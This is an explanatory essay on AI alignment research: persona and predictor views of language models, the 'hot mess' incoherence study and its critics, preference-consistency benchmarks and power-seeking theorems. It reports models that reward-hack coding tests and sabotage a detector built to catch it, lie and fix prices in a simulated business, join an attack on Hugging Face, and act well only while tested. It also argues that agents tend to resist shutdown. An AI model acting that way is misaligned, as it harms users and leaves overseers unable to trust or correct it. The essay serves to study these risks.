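The argument that a predictor doesn't choose its outputs for their effects relies on pre-training never scoring those effects. Reinforcement learning does score them, because it rewards the result of a whole answer or a series of actions.

A small amount of this training can leave the model a predictor. Under the penalty described earlier for departing from the base model, the best policy multiplies the base probability of each answer by exp(r/β). If the reward r is the logarithm of the probability that a user would approve of the answer, then at β = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and the model predicts answers given that the user approved. Suppose a base model gives careful and careless answers equally often, and users approve of 80% of the careful ones and 40% of the careless ones. At β = 1, the share of careful answers rises to 67%. At β = 0.1, the approval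 probability is raised to the tenth power, and the share rises to 99.9%. Developers have used values of β as low as 0.001. Training usually stops well before it reaches the best policy, but at such values the training objective is almost entirely to maximise the reward.

It is unclear whether this creates new goals or draws on old characters. Programs have learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning without any human games, so they can't have learned to pursue a win by imitating people. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pre-training data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve chess puzzles from scratch. They argue that training will usually adapt existing characters because that is easier than building a new agent, but that this may change as developers do more reinforcement learning.

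They also describe how a system could acquire a goal that none of its characters has. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers reward it for being well informed but also for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives the user although neither character is lying, so someone who studied only the characters would miss the deception.

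One of their experiments shows that post-trained models are no longer pure predictors. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin, then set a harmless probability problem if it lands heads or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was completing the user's words, not its own. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the pre-trained version typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

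This could mean that the network itself has acquired preferences, or that the Assistant's traits carry over into other text. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, however, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. This counts against the network having one stable goal of its own, since a maximiser would not usually abandon its goal because formatting was missing.

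Reinforcement learning can also change the character. Anthropic's public summary *The persona selection model* reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks led to wider misalignment. In the 2025 experiment, a model learned to exploit flaws in the tests that scored its programs. When researchers then asked it to help build a detector for this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared. A model that had simply learned to maximise test scores might also sabotage a detector, since the detector could lower its scores. But changing the prompt should not have affected how such a model turned out, because the rewards were the same.

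More recent behaviour is harder to interpret. In a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 followed an instruction to maximise profits by fixing prices with competitors and lying in negotiations. Either a profit-maximiser or a model playing a ruthless businessman would do this. The Hugging Face attack looks like the work of maximisers, but at least one agent refused to take part. If that agent ran on the same model as the others, a network that can produce different characters would explain the refusal better than one with a single fixed goal. Marks and colleagues did not find that the persona model became less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, though they call this an intuitive judgement.

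### A predictor without characters

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to avoid the characters altogether. With several colleagues, he proposed a design in 2025 called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. One part generates theories that could account for the data and gives each a probability. Another part answers questions by averaging over the theories:

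P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Scientists could use it to suggest explanations and experiments. It could also serve as a check on other AI systems. Suppose an agent that guards a house asks for permission to take over the fire brigade. Under one theory, which has a 90% probability of being right, the chance that someone dies as a result is 0.1%. Under another, which has a 10% probability, the chance is 20%. The weighted average is about 2.1%, so a rule that forbids any action with a risk above 1% would stop the agent, whereas a system that relied only on the more probable theory would let it go ahead.

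An ordinary language model can't be trusted with this job, because it predicts what people would write about the risk. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a prompt can only specify what a camera shows, such as a diamond in a vault, and not whether the diamond is really there. Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and to estimate separately whether it is true. Training a network to do this is difficult, because developers often can't check what is true either. The proposal is a design for a safer system, and isn't by itself a reason to expect companies to build one.

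### Predictions that change the world

One objection to all predictors is that people act on the forecasts they read. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if the published forecast is below one half, but a 99% chance if the forecast is higher, because customers will rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 20% and 99% would then both be correct. The average log loss is 0.50 for the lower forecast and 0.06 for the higher one, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. A system that chose its forecasts for accuracy would therefore publish the 99% forecast, and the bank would almost certainly fail.

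A model trained only on documents that already exist gets no reward for this, so its training neither favours nor discourages the higher forecast. But if developers kept training it on the results of its own published forecasts, they would reward it for choosing disaster. They could instead ask it what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, and train it only on cases in which nobody did. Its answer would then be accurate about a world slightly different from ours, which may be an acceptable drawback.

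What people write about today's chatbots can also influence later ones, because it ends up in their training data. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training data made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. They want developers to add stories about admirable AI systems. The same finding suggests that widely read predictions of dangerous AI could make dangerous AI slightly more likely.

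### Turning a predictor into an agent

The other main objection is that a predictor can easily be turned into an agent. A short program can list the available actions, use the predictor to forecast the outcome of each, and carry out the one with the best forecast. That program is a maximiser, even though the predictor inside it has no goals. It also has the same problem with the camera. If it searches for the action that leads to the most happy people on screen, it may find one that makes people look happy without making them happy.

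Users can get a similar effect by asking the predictor to continue the words of someone with a goal. According to *How would a language model become goal directed*, an answer on an online forum, nobody expects a system trained purely to predict the next word to seek power, but people will probably combine such systems with others that might. The answer describes imitation as fairly safe if the person imitated is well-intentioned.

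Defenders reply that these dangers come from how people use predictors. Hubinger and colleagues would ask a predictor for the work of human researchers and leave the planning to people, and Bengio would use his system to restrain agents. These proposals are reasonable for a careful developer but weaker as forecasts, because agents are useful and companies have already put their predictors through reinforcement learning and given them tools. The pure predictor describes the first stage of training well, but it is a poor default model of the systems that companies now sell.

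## The hypothesis that capable AI will be incoherent

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher who now works at Anthropic, proposed the "hot mess" hypothesis that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He had in mind humans, who seem to be the cleverest animals on Earth, yet have goals that conflict and change over time, and often work against themselves. If reinforcement learning keeps pushing language models towards pursuing outcomes, we might instead expect their mistakes to look more and more like the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

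Sohl-Dickstein meant this as a descriptive model. The usual warnings about AI assume a system that is both very intelligent and single-minded, and he thought people had taken the single-mindedness for granted. Pursuing only one goal is a tight constraint on behaviour, and he expected it to become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. If he is right, AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than a takeover. They should also give more warning, because an incoherent system would misbehave at every stage of its development, whereas a single-minded system with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until the difference mattered.

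### The survey

Sohl-Dickstein tested his hypothesis with 14 acquaintances who had research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up one list each, covering machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. One person did two of these jobs. The coherence group judged, among other things, how well each entry's behaviour could be explained as trying to optimise a single fixed utility function. He did not tell them his hypothesis.

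Within each category, entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Machine learning models also ranked far below living creatures of similar intelligence for coherence. People gave fairly similar rankings for intelligence but widely different ones for coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence in different ways.

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot, and it is weak evidence. A thermostat looks coherent because it does one simple thing. Google pursues many goals, some of them unrelated, so its behaviour is harder to sum up even when it pursues each of them well. He admitted that people may call an action incoherent because they don't understand it.

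He also pointed out that an agent could become less coherent and more effective at the same time. Suppose an agent's effectiveness is its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. An agent that has an ability of 10 and applies 90% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while one that has an ability of 100 and applies only 50% of it coherently has an effectiveness of 50. The hypothesis could therefore be true of an AI system that is much better than any human at achieving its goals.

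### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced people's impressions with a measurement. (Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors.) They gave a model the same question many times and split its average error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from the scatter:

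Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and in 30 attempts a model chooses A 18 times and B 12 times. We can write each answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The average answer is then 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so

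Bias² = (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32

Variance = 0.6 × (0.4² + 0.4²) + 0.4 × (0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.48

The total error is 0.80 and the error-incoherence is 0.48/0.80 = 0.6. The error-incoherence would be 0 if the model had chosen B every time, and 0.73 if it had divided its 12 wrong answers equally between B, C and D. Hägele and colleagues mostly use a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared distances, which gave similar results.

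It is no coincidence that the model in the example was right 60% of the time and had an error-incoherence of 0.6. When a model only ever gives the right answer and one particular wrong answer, its error-incoherence on that question always equals its share of right answers. A model that gets the question right 99% of the time therefore scores 0.99. (A whole test adds up the errors from many questions, so a model that gets most of them right every time and the rest wrong every time scores 0.)

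A model can therefore have a high score and still make very few errors. Suppose model A has an average error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and model B has an average error of 0.04, of which 0.03 is variance. Model A's error-incoherence is 0.25 and model B's is 0.75. Model B's score is three times as high, but it has lower variance and a consistent error of only 0.01, compared with 0.30 for model A.

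### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in mid-2025, with Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks came from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions; MMLU, which has exam questions on 57 subjects; and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result. They also used questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its objectives.

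On every task and for every model, errors were more incoherent when the model had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

Harder questions usually take longer, so length might simply be a sign of difficulty. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared longer-than-median attempts at each question with shorter ones. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more incoherent. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they split attempts by number of actions.

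This comparison accounts for differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes incoherence. A model that is unsure may both write more and answer less predictably. Critics have also suggested that a short argument may support only one plausible answer to a question, while longer arguments can support several. In that case, the pattern would come from the questions and be little evidence about the models.

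Hägele and colleagues also changed the length of reasoning directly, by giving models a larger reasoning budget. Error-incoherence then fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They think a larger budget probably helps a model notice and correct its mistakes. The correlation between longer reasoning and greater incoherence looks solid, but the best evidence on cause suggests that, if anything, longer reasoning reduces incoherence.

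The correlation was worth finding, although some commenters thought it trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes. Mistakes can become more common without becoming more random. For example, a pupil who has learned the wrong formula for the area of a circle will get the same wrong answer every time, however hard the exam is. The models' errors on long tasks mostly vary from one attempt to the next.

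### Larger models

The effect of model size on incoherence depends on how hard the questions are. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long one large Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group. Variance also fell, but much more slowly on the hardest questions. Larger models' errors were therefore less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones.

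For example, suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20 on hard questions, and a large model has 0.10 and 0.12. The large model is better on both measures, and its total error is 0.22 instead of 0.50. But its error-incoherence is higher, at 0.55 compared with 0.40 for the small model.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the blogger RobertM disputed the results on model size. He noted that in Google's Gemma 3 models, which Hägele and colleagues had also tested, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. He thought the increases for Qwen3 looked like noise. Llama 3, a third model family, did not show the increase on hard MMLU questions.

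In a comment under *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the study's authors replied that two of their three settings showed a clear positive relationship between intelligence and incoherence, and that only the language model tests gave mixed results. This is weaker support than it sounds, because one of the two settings is the 2023 survey of opinions and the other uses tiny transformers that never learned language. The data do support the authors' more modest conclusion that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent.

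### Transformers that imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues trained tiny transformers to copy a simple optimiser, a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by going downhill in steps of fixed length. The transformers, which ranged in size up to about 5 million parameters, learned from 20,000 recorded paths to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position. Each transformer then followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

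Every transformer's errors became more incoherent as it took more steps. Larger transformers finished closer to the lowest point, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the transformers learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. If advanced AI develops in the same order, it is more likely to fail at the right goal than to pursue a wrong one competently.

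The experiment addresses a good question, but its result may not carry over to advanced AI. RobertM objects that the small transformers had a large bias because they lacked ability, rather than because they had learned the wrong goal. All the training paths also led to the same minimum, so the transformers had no other goal to learn by mistake.

The variance here also measures something different, the scatter between different starting points rather than between repeated attempts. The transformers always chose the most probable next digit, so each would follow the same path every time it started from the same point. An optimiser with steps of fixed length usually can't stop exactly at the lowest point, so even a transformer that copied it perfectly would finish slightly to one side or another. If these small misses cancelled out on average, nearly all of its tiny error would count as incoherence.

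### Averaging several answers

Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces error-incoherence. They had o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged, as statistical theory predicts. If a single answer has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30, its error-incoherence is 0.75. The average of ten answers has a variance of 0.03, so error-incoherence falls to 0.03/(0.10 + 0.03), or about 0.23.

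Hägele and colleagues consider this method impractical for many real tasks, because an agent that has already sent an email can't average it with nine other drafts. But where developers can use the method, it removes random errors and leaves consistent ones. The failures that reach users may therefore be more systematic than an experiment on single answers would suggest.

### Why the authors expected incoherence

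Hägele and colleagues offer two reasons to expect incoherence, though they did not test what causes it. One is that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning its state changes step by step according to a rule. Only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed objective, so we shouldn't expect a model to do so unless considerable effort goes into making it one that does.

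RobertM replied, using an answer he got from Claude, that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare. Training doesn't pick systems at random, and it has produced many that write good English. The authors accepted the comparison and said this was their point, since almost every interesting property takes hard work to produce. But AI companies are already working hard to build systems that achieve difficult outcomes, so the argument gives little reason to expect the companies to fail.

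The other reason is that random errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them. But consistent errors build up too, and in the simplest case they build up faster. Suppose each step adds a random error with a variance of 1 and a consistent error of 0.1, and nothing corrects either. After n steps, the variance is n and the squared bias is (0.1 × n)². Error-incoherence is then about 0.91 after 10 steps, 0.50 after 100 and 0.09 after 1,000. Real models may behave differently, because they can correct some errors and make others worse. But the build-up of random errors doesn't by itself explain why error-incoherence would rise with length.

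### Inconsistent failures can still be competent

RobertM's main complaint is that the study gives incoherence a narrow, technical definition and then draws conclusions that rely on the word's ordinary meaning. We would normally call an agent incoherent if it couldn't carry out a plan, but a system with high error-incoherence may plan very well. For example, suppose an agent does its job properly in 999 out of 1,000 runs, and in the other run skilfully empties the company's bank account. If we score each run as right or wrong, its error-incoherence is 0.999, even though the theft took many well-chosen steps.

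RobertM makes the same point with a model that has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The authors replied that this would be a much better position, because any wrong goal would vary between copies of the model and over time. That is reassuring if a disaster would need thousands of copies to cooperate for months, but less so if one run can do permanent damage.

The score can also penalise good strategy. A commenter pointed out that the best way to play many games is to choose at random. A security guard who varies his rounds so that burglars can't predict them will look incoherent if we grade him against one "correct" route.

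RobertM also thinks the study assumes away deceptive systems, which behave well while being tested. The authors disagree, arguing that a deceptive system would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. That is correct for failures after the deception ends. During a test, however, such a system would give the answers its examiners wanted, so its wrong goal would add nothing to the measured bias.

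One commenter argued that high variance in a system's failures is some evidence against the system being competent but having a wrong goal. A very capable system with a wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, because it can identify the action that best serves that goal. It could in principle pick a new goal at random for each attempt, but it might then also change goals from one day to the next and achieve very little. The same commenter thought the study's evidence for confusion rather than scheming was extremely weak for AI much more capable than today's. This seems about right, because the argument applies best to systems that fail often, and much less to a rare, well-executed theft.

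### Different failures with the same score

Another critic argues that the score combines failures that have different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction from thousands of words earlier. It may act without checking a fact that one question would have revealed. Or it may have all the relevant information and weigh it badly. Suppose a user tells a coding agent at the start never to touch the live database, and hours later the agent deletes it. If the agent had forgotten the instruction, repeating it just before the deletion should prevent the mistake. If it didn't realise which database it was using, an easy way to check should help. If it would delete the database even with the reminder and the check, its priorities are probably the problem.

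The critic expects that agents become more incoherent on longer tasks mostly because they have more time to forget, and that bad priorities are rare. Nobody seems to have run these tests on the study's data, so the prediction is still a guess. The prediction matters for forecasting because a developer could fix forgetting with better memory, which would make the agent more reliable at pursuing whatever goal it has.

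### What the authors changed

In their replies to RobertM, the authors accepted part of the criticism. They said that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. They distinguished this from how many errors a model makes and from whether the errors within a single attempt are related. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and apologised for writing the blog post much more hastily than the paper.

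The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" where the abstract had said "incoherence". The changes to the blog post go further:

| Subject | Original blog post | Revised blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Future failures | The results are "evidence" that they may resemble industrial accidents | The results are "a piece of evidence" for this |
| Longer tasks | Variance dominates on complex tasks | Variance dominates errors on long tasks, which is the most robust finding |
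| Larger models | Scale doesn't imply "supercoherence" | Scale doesn't imply that errors will be more coherent |
| Final point | Unpredictable AI is still dangerous | The method needs well-defined targets, so it can't measure much about hidden or open-ended goals |

The revisions correct the paper's vocabulary more than its conclusions. The paper still predicts that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The experiments don't support such a broad forecast, because they used tasks with known right answers and models that were unlikely to have hidden goals.

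Both versions of the blog post make an exception for goals that developers train into a system by mistake. The paper divides bias into a part that comes from a model's failure to learn its training objective and a part that comes from the difference between that objective and what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues worry that as models become more capable, the first part and the variance will both shrink towards zero, and the second part will dominate. A system trained on a badly chosen reward could then very consistently maximise the wrong thing. They conclude that researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well.

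The Hugging Face attack looks more like this exception than like a hot mess, because so many agents worked towards the same end. But they could read one another's messages, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a shared tendency than independent agreement would be.

### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Error-incoherence applies only to questions that have a right answer. The argument from exploitation concerns a different kind of coherence, which is whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another, whatever it prefers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues studied this by asking language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and looking for a utility function that would predict the choices.

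Their method allows for some randomness in each choice. Suppose a model prefers outcome X to Y 90% of the time, and Y to Z 90% of the time. If equal amounts of random noise affect each outcome's utility, the model should prefer X to Z about 99.5% of the time. A model that preferred Z to X would have cyclic preferences, and no utility function would fit it well. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fitted a utility function better and formed fewer cycles. The hot mess hypothesis predicts the opposite, at least on the survey's definition of coherence as optimising a single utility function.

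However, a forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. A model with no preference between the outcomes still has to name one, and it may do so because of the wording or the order of the options. If it always picks the first option, averaging over both orders makes it look perfectly indifferent, even though it is following an irrelevant rule. Researchers therefore need to know how much a model's choices change when only the presentation changes.

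Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, tested this with gambles. They offered a model a choice between a 50% chance of 20 imaginary tokens and a guaranteed amount that varied from 5 to 15, and repeated each choice 50 times. The point at which a model switches to the guaranteed amount shows its attitude to risk. A model that maximises the expected number of tokens switches at about 10, which their method records as roughly 9.5.

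OpenAI's full-sized models got steadily closer to this figure, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Newer models also generally gave more stable answers when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. For the most recent models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, putting the guaranteed payment before or after the gamble made no difference.

Claude Opus 5 was an exception. Its switching point moved by 0.95 tokens with the order of the options, and by 1.46 depending on whether it saw all the guaranteed amounts together or one at a time. It was much less stable than the other models by Mikaelson and colleagues' own figures, although they describe it as more stable. If order alone can move the switching point from 8.5 to 9.4, the model will take a guaranteed 9 tokens when the options come in one order and gamble when they come in the other. No utility function for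 tokens can explain both choices. One of the most capable models of 2026 therefore had less consistent preferences than its competitors, so consistency doesn't follow automatically from capability.

Other changes in behaviour are easier to reconcile with consistent preferences. When the stakes were dollars, several leading models became more cautious as the gamble's expected value rose from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, would give up about 10% of the expected value for certainty at $10 and 24% at $10 million. Kimi K3 switched to the guaranteed payment 1.82 tokens earlier when choosing for a human than when choosing for itself. An agent can do both and still maximise expected utility if its utility function depends on how much is at stake and who receives the payoff.

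Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are stable because they calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is worded. If so, the stability may reflect how the models do arithmetic problems more than their preferences. Mikaelson and colleagues found some support for this in older models, which were closer to neutral about risk when they could reason before answering or see all the options at once.

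Models can also be stable without maximising expected value. In some realistic scenarios, a low result had a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. Models then avoided the risk even when the gamble had the higher expected value, and rewording the question moved their switching points by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale adjusted for the size of the gamble. In scenarios where the low result was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue, rewording moved them by 0.15 to 0.24. A model that always refuses to cross a threshold can be as predictable as one that always calculates an expected value, so we can't infer from a model's consistency that it is maximising anything as simple as money or tokens.

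These are still answers to hypothetical questions, and all the gambles had even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such answers may not predict what a model does as an agent, and they did not test whether the models have coherent utilities. A chatbot could answer questions about imaginary tokens with perfect consistency and still lose track of its task during a long job.

### METR's time horizons

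METR's time horizons are about coherence in the practical sense of being able to keep making progress on a long task until it is finished. METR finds out how long each task takes skilled people, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. A horizon of four hours means the agent has about an even chance of finishing a job that would take a skilled person four hours, though the agent itself might need only 20 minutes.

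Horizons have grown very fast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). It finds that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter horizon at which agents succeed 80% of the time.

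The latest figures are much less certain than the trend. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so we can't tell from them whether progress has sped up or slowed down since Mythos Preview. The tasks are also mostly software problems with a clear test of success. Results might be very different for work with no clear finishing point, such as a manager's job.

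Some of RobertM's readers thought these trends made the hot mess hypothesis ridiculous, because a company can't sell agents for long tasks if they become less coherent as they improve. The authors replied that these critics were confusing the number of errors with their type. AI companies work hard to reduce errors but don't try to control how much of the remaining error is random. This answers the objection to the 2026 study, since an agent can complete more long tasks while its remaining failures become less predictable. It helps the original 2023 hypothesis less, because an agent that finishes a 12-hour job has directed its actions at one result for a long time, and agents have become much better at this as they have become more intelligent.

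Agents with the same time horizon can fail in different ways. At its 50% horizon, one agent might succeed at every task half the time, while another always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest. If we score each attempt as a success or a failure, error-incoherence is 0.5 for the first agent and 0 for the second. Pass-or-fail scoring can also miss incoherent behaviour. An agent that attempts a 1,000-hour task 30 times and fails each time for a different reason has an error-incoherence of 0, because its score never changes. Someone would have to read what it did to find out whether it was pursuing a wrong goal or behaving incoherently.

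## Which predictions survive when the agent is not a maximiser

An agent that settles for less than the best, or fails differently each time, might still tend to keep itself running. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that most reward functions give a maximiser reason to stay active and keep its options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many agents that don't maximise. The theorem depends on whether changing an agent's goal can redirect its choices.

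### Retargetable ways of deciding

Let A and B be two separate sets of outcomes, and let θ be the setting of the agent's goal, such as a list of utilities, one for each outcome. A setting favours B if it makes the agent more likely to bring about an outcome in B than one in A. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes produces a new setting.

A way of deciding is retargetable from A to B if some swap turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. Suppose n different swaps do this and never produce the same setting twice. Then, among all the rearrangements of any list of utilities,

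number of settings that favour B ≥ n × number of settings that favour A

The proof works by counting. Each setting that favours A leads to n settings that favour B, and none of these appears twice, so at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

This connects to power because an agent can usually reach more outcomes by staying active than by shutting down. If A contains only shutdown and B contains 500 outcomes that require the agent to stay active, at least 500 times as many of a maximiser's settings favour staying active as favour shutdown.

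### Pac-Man and the ghost

In Turner and Tadepalli's main example, the video-game character Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. A maximiser chooses the outcome worth 10, so it dies in the two assignments where death is worth 10 and survives in the other four.

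A satisficer with a threshold of 3 chooses at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. If death is worth 0, both of these are fruit, so it always survives. Otherwise one is death and the other is fruit, so it survives with probability one half. For comparison, the table includes an agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random and a stubborn agent that always goes to the ghost.

| Utility of death | Arrangements | Maximiser survives | Satisficer survives | Random agent survives | Stubborn agent survives |
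|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| Average | | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0% |

The stubborn agent isn't retargetable, because changing its utilities doesn't affect what it does. The random agent ignores its utilities too, but it counts as retargetable because it never favours death. Turner and Tadepalli's own figures show the satisficer favouring survival in only a third of the arrangements, with ties in the rest, although they describe it as doing so in two thirds, like the maximiser. The theorem still holds, since no arrangement makes the satisficer more likely to die than to survive.

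The averages match because two of the three outcomes are fruit. A rule that depends only on utilities picks each outcome equally often across the six arrangements, so even an agent that always picks the worst outcome gets fruit, and so survives, in four of them. The theorem therefore extends the prediction of survival to non-maximisers, but partly because the prediction is so weak that an agent choosing at random also satisfies it.

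Heitzig, who leads the SatisfIA project, said he had yet to see a formal argument that a non-maximiser would be as likely as a maximiser to pursue power. The theorem provides one for agents that consider only expected utility, including those that aim for a middling range of it. But it doesn't cover SatisfIA's designs, which also use criteria such as how far an action departs from normal human behaviour.

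Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers assumes a base distribution that gives every option the same probability, but a quantilizer is meant to start from behaviour that people trust. Suppose the trusted player goes to the ghost 98% of the time and to each of the two fruits 1% of the time, and q = 0.05. If death is the worst outcome, the top 5% consists of 2% fruit and 3% ghost, so the quantilizer survives with probability 2/5. It survives with probability 1/5 if death ranks second, and never if death is best. Death is now more likely than survival in all six arrangements. For a real system, the equivalent would be a base distribution drawn from the behaviour of workers who almost always stop when told to.

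The prediction also depends on whether the goal ranks final outcomes or single actions. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible moves. Suppose the player dies unless it first climbs down the ladder. A maximiser that ranks final outcomes will usually climb down, because most outcomes require it to be alive. But a maximiser that assigns a reward to each move and picks the highest will make a fatal move in four fifths of the possible ways to order those rewards. A system that has learned to score each action without looking ahead therefore need not show the same tendency.

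### Does better training make agents easier to retarget?

Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge to argue that the tendency will grow as training methods improve. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. The first room contains a key, and later rooms contain other items, such as a sword. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room whatever the items are worth, so changing the rewards cannot retarget it to other rooms. An algorithm that explores a few more rooms can find the sword. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two values will make it leave to get the sword. Go-Explore, an algorithm from 2021, explores much more of the game and so should be even easier to retarget.

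Turner and Tadepalli suspect that this is true in general. People value training methods that work for many tasks, and such a method must be able to produce agents that bring about many different outcomes. Today's agents may be safe to switch off only because they can't yet learn the long series of actions needed to prevent it. Turner and Tadepalli call parts of this argument speculation, but it has held up fairly well, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out a long series of actions that nobody had asked for.

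However, retargetability also helps developers. If changing the reward can turn an agent that shuts down into one that doesn't, it can do the reverse. A method that could produce only one kind of behaviour would be much harder to correct. The danger is that developers choose the wrong reward, or that training gives the agent a goal that doesn't match it. We can't infer from the theorem how often either will happen.

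### From most goals to actual goals

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI reason to take over the world. The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether such claims about possible objectives support forecasts about AI. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concentrates on the 2021 theorem, but he thinks many of his objections also apply to later theorems.

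Thorstad separates two claims that people often confuse: that power would help agents with many different goals, and that such agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A forecast of catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and it doesn't show that an agent would harm anyone to do so. In the theorem's sense of power, an agent that wants to save the whales has more power when it is better able to save them.

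Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe the options. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either telling an AI about Dreamland would make it safe, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide.

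In Pac-Man, the fractions also depend on how outcomes are counted. The game has four ghosts, and if death by each one is a separate outcome, four of the six outcomes are deaths. A maximiser with six different utilities then dies in two thirds of the arrangements, compared with one third when all deaths count as one outcome, although the game is the same. This is a strong objection to reading the theorem's fractions as probabilities.

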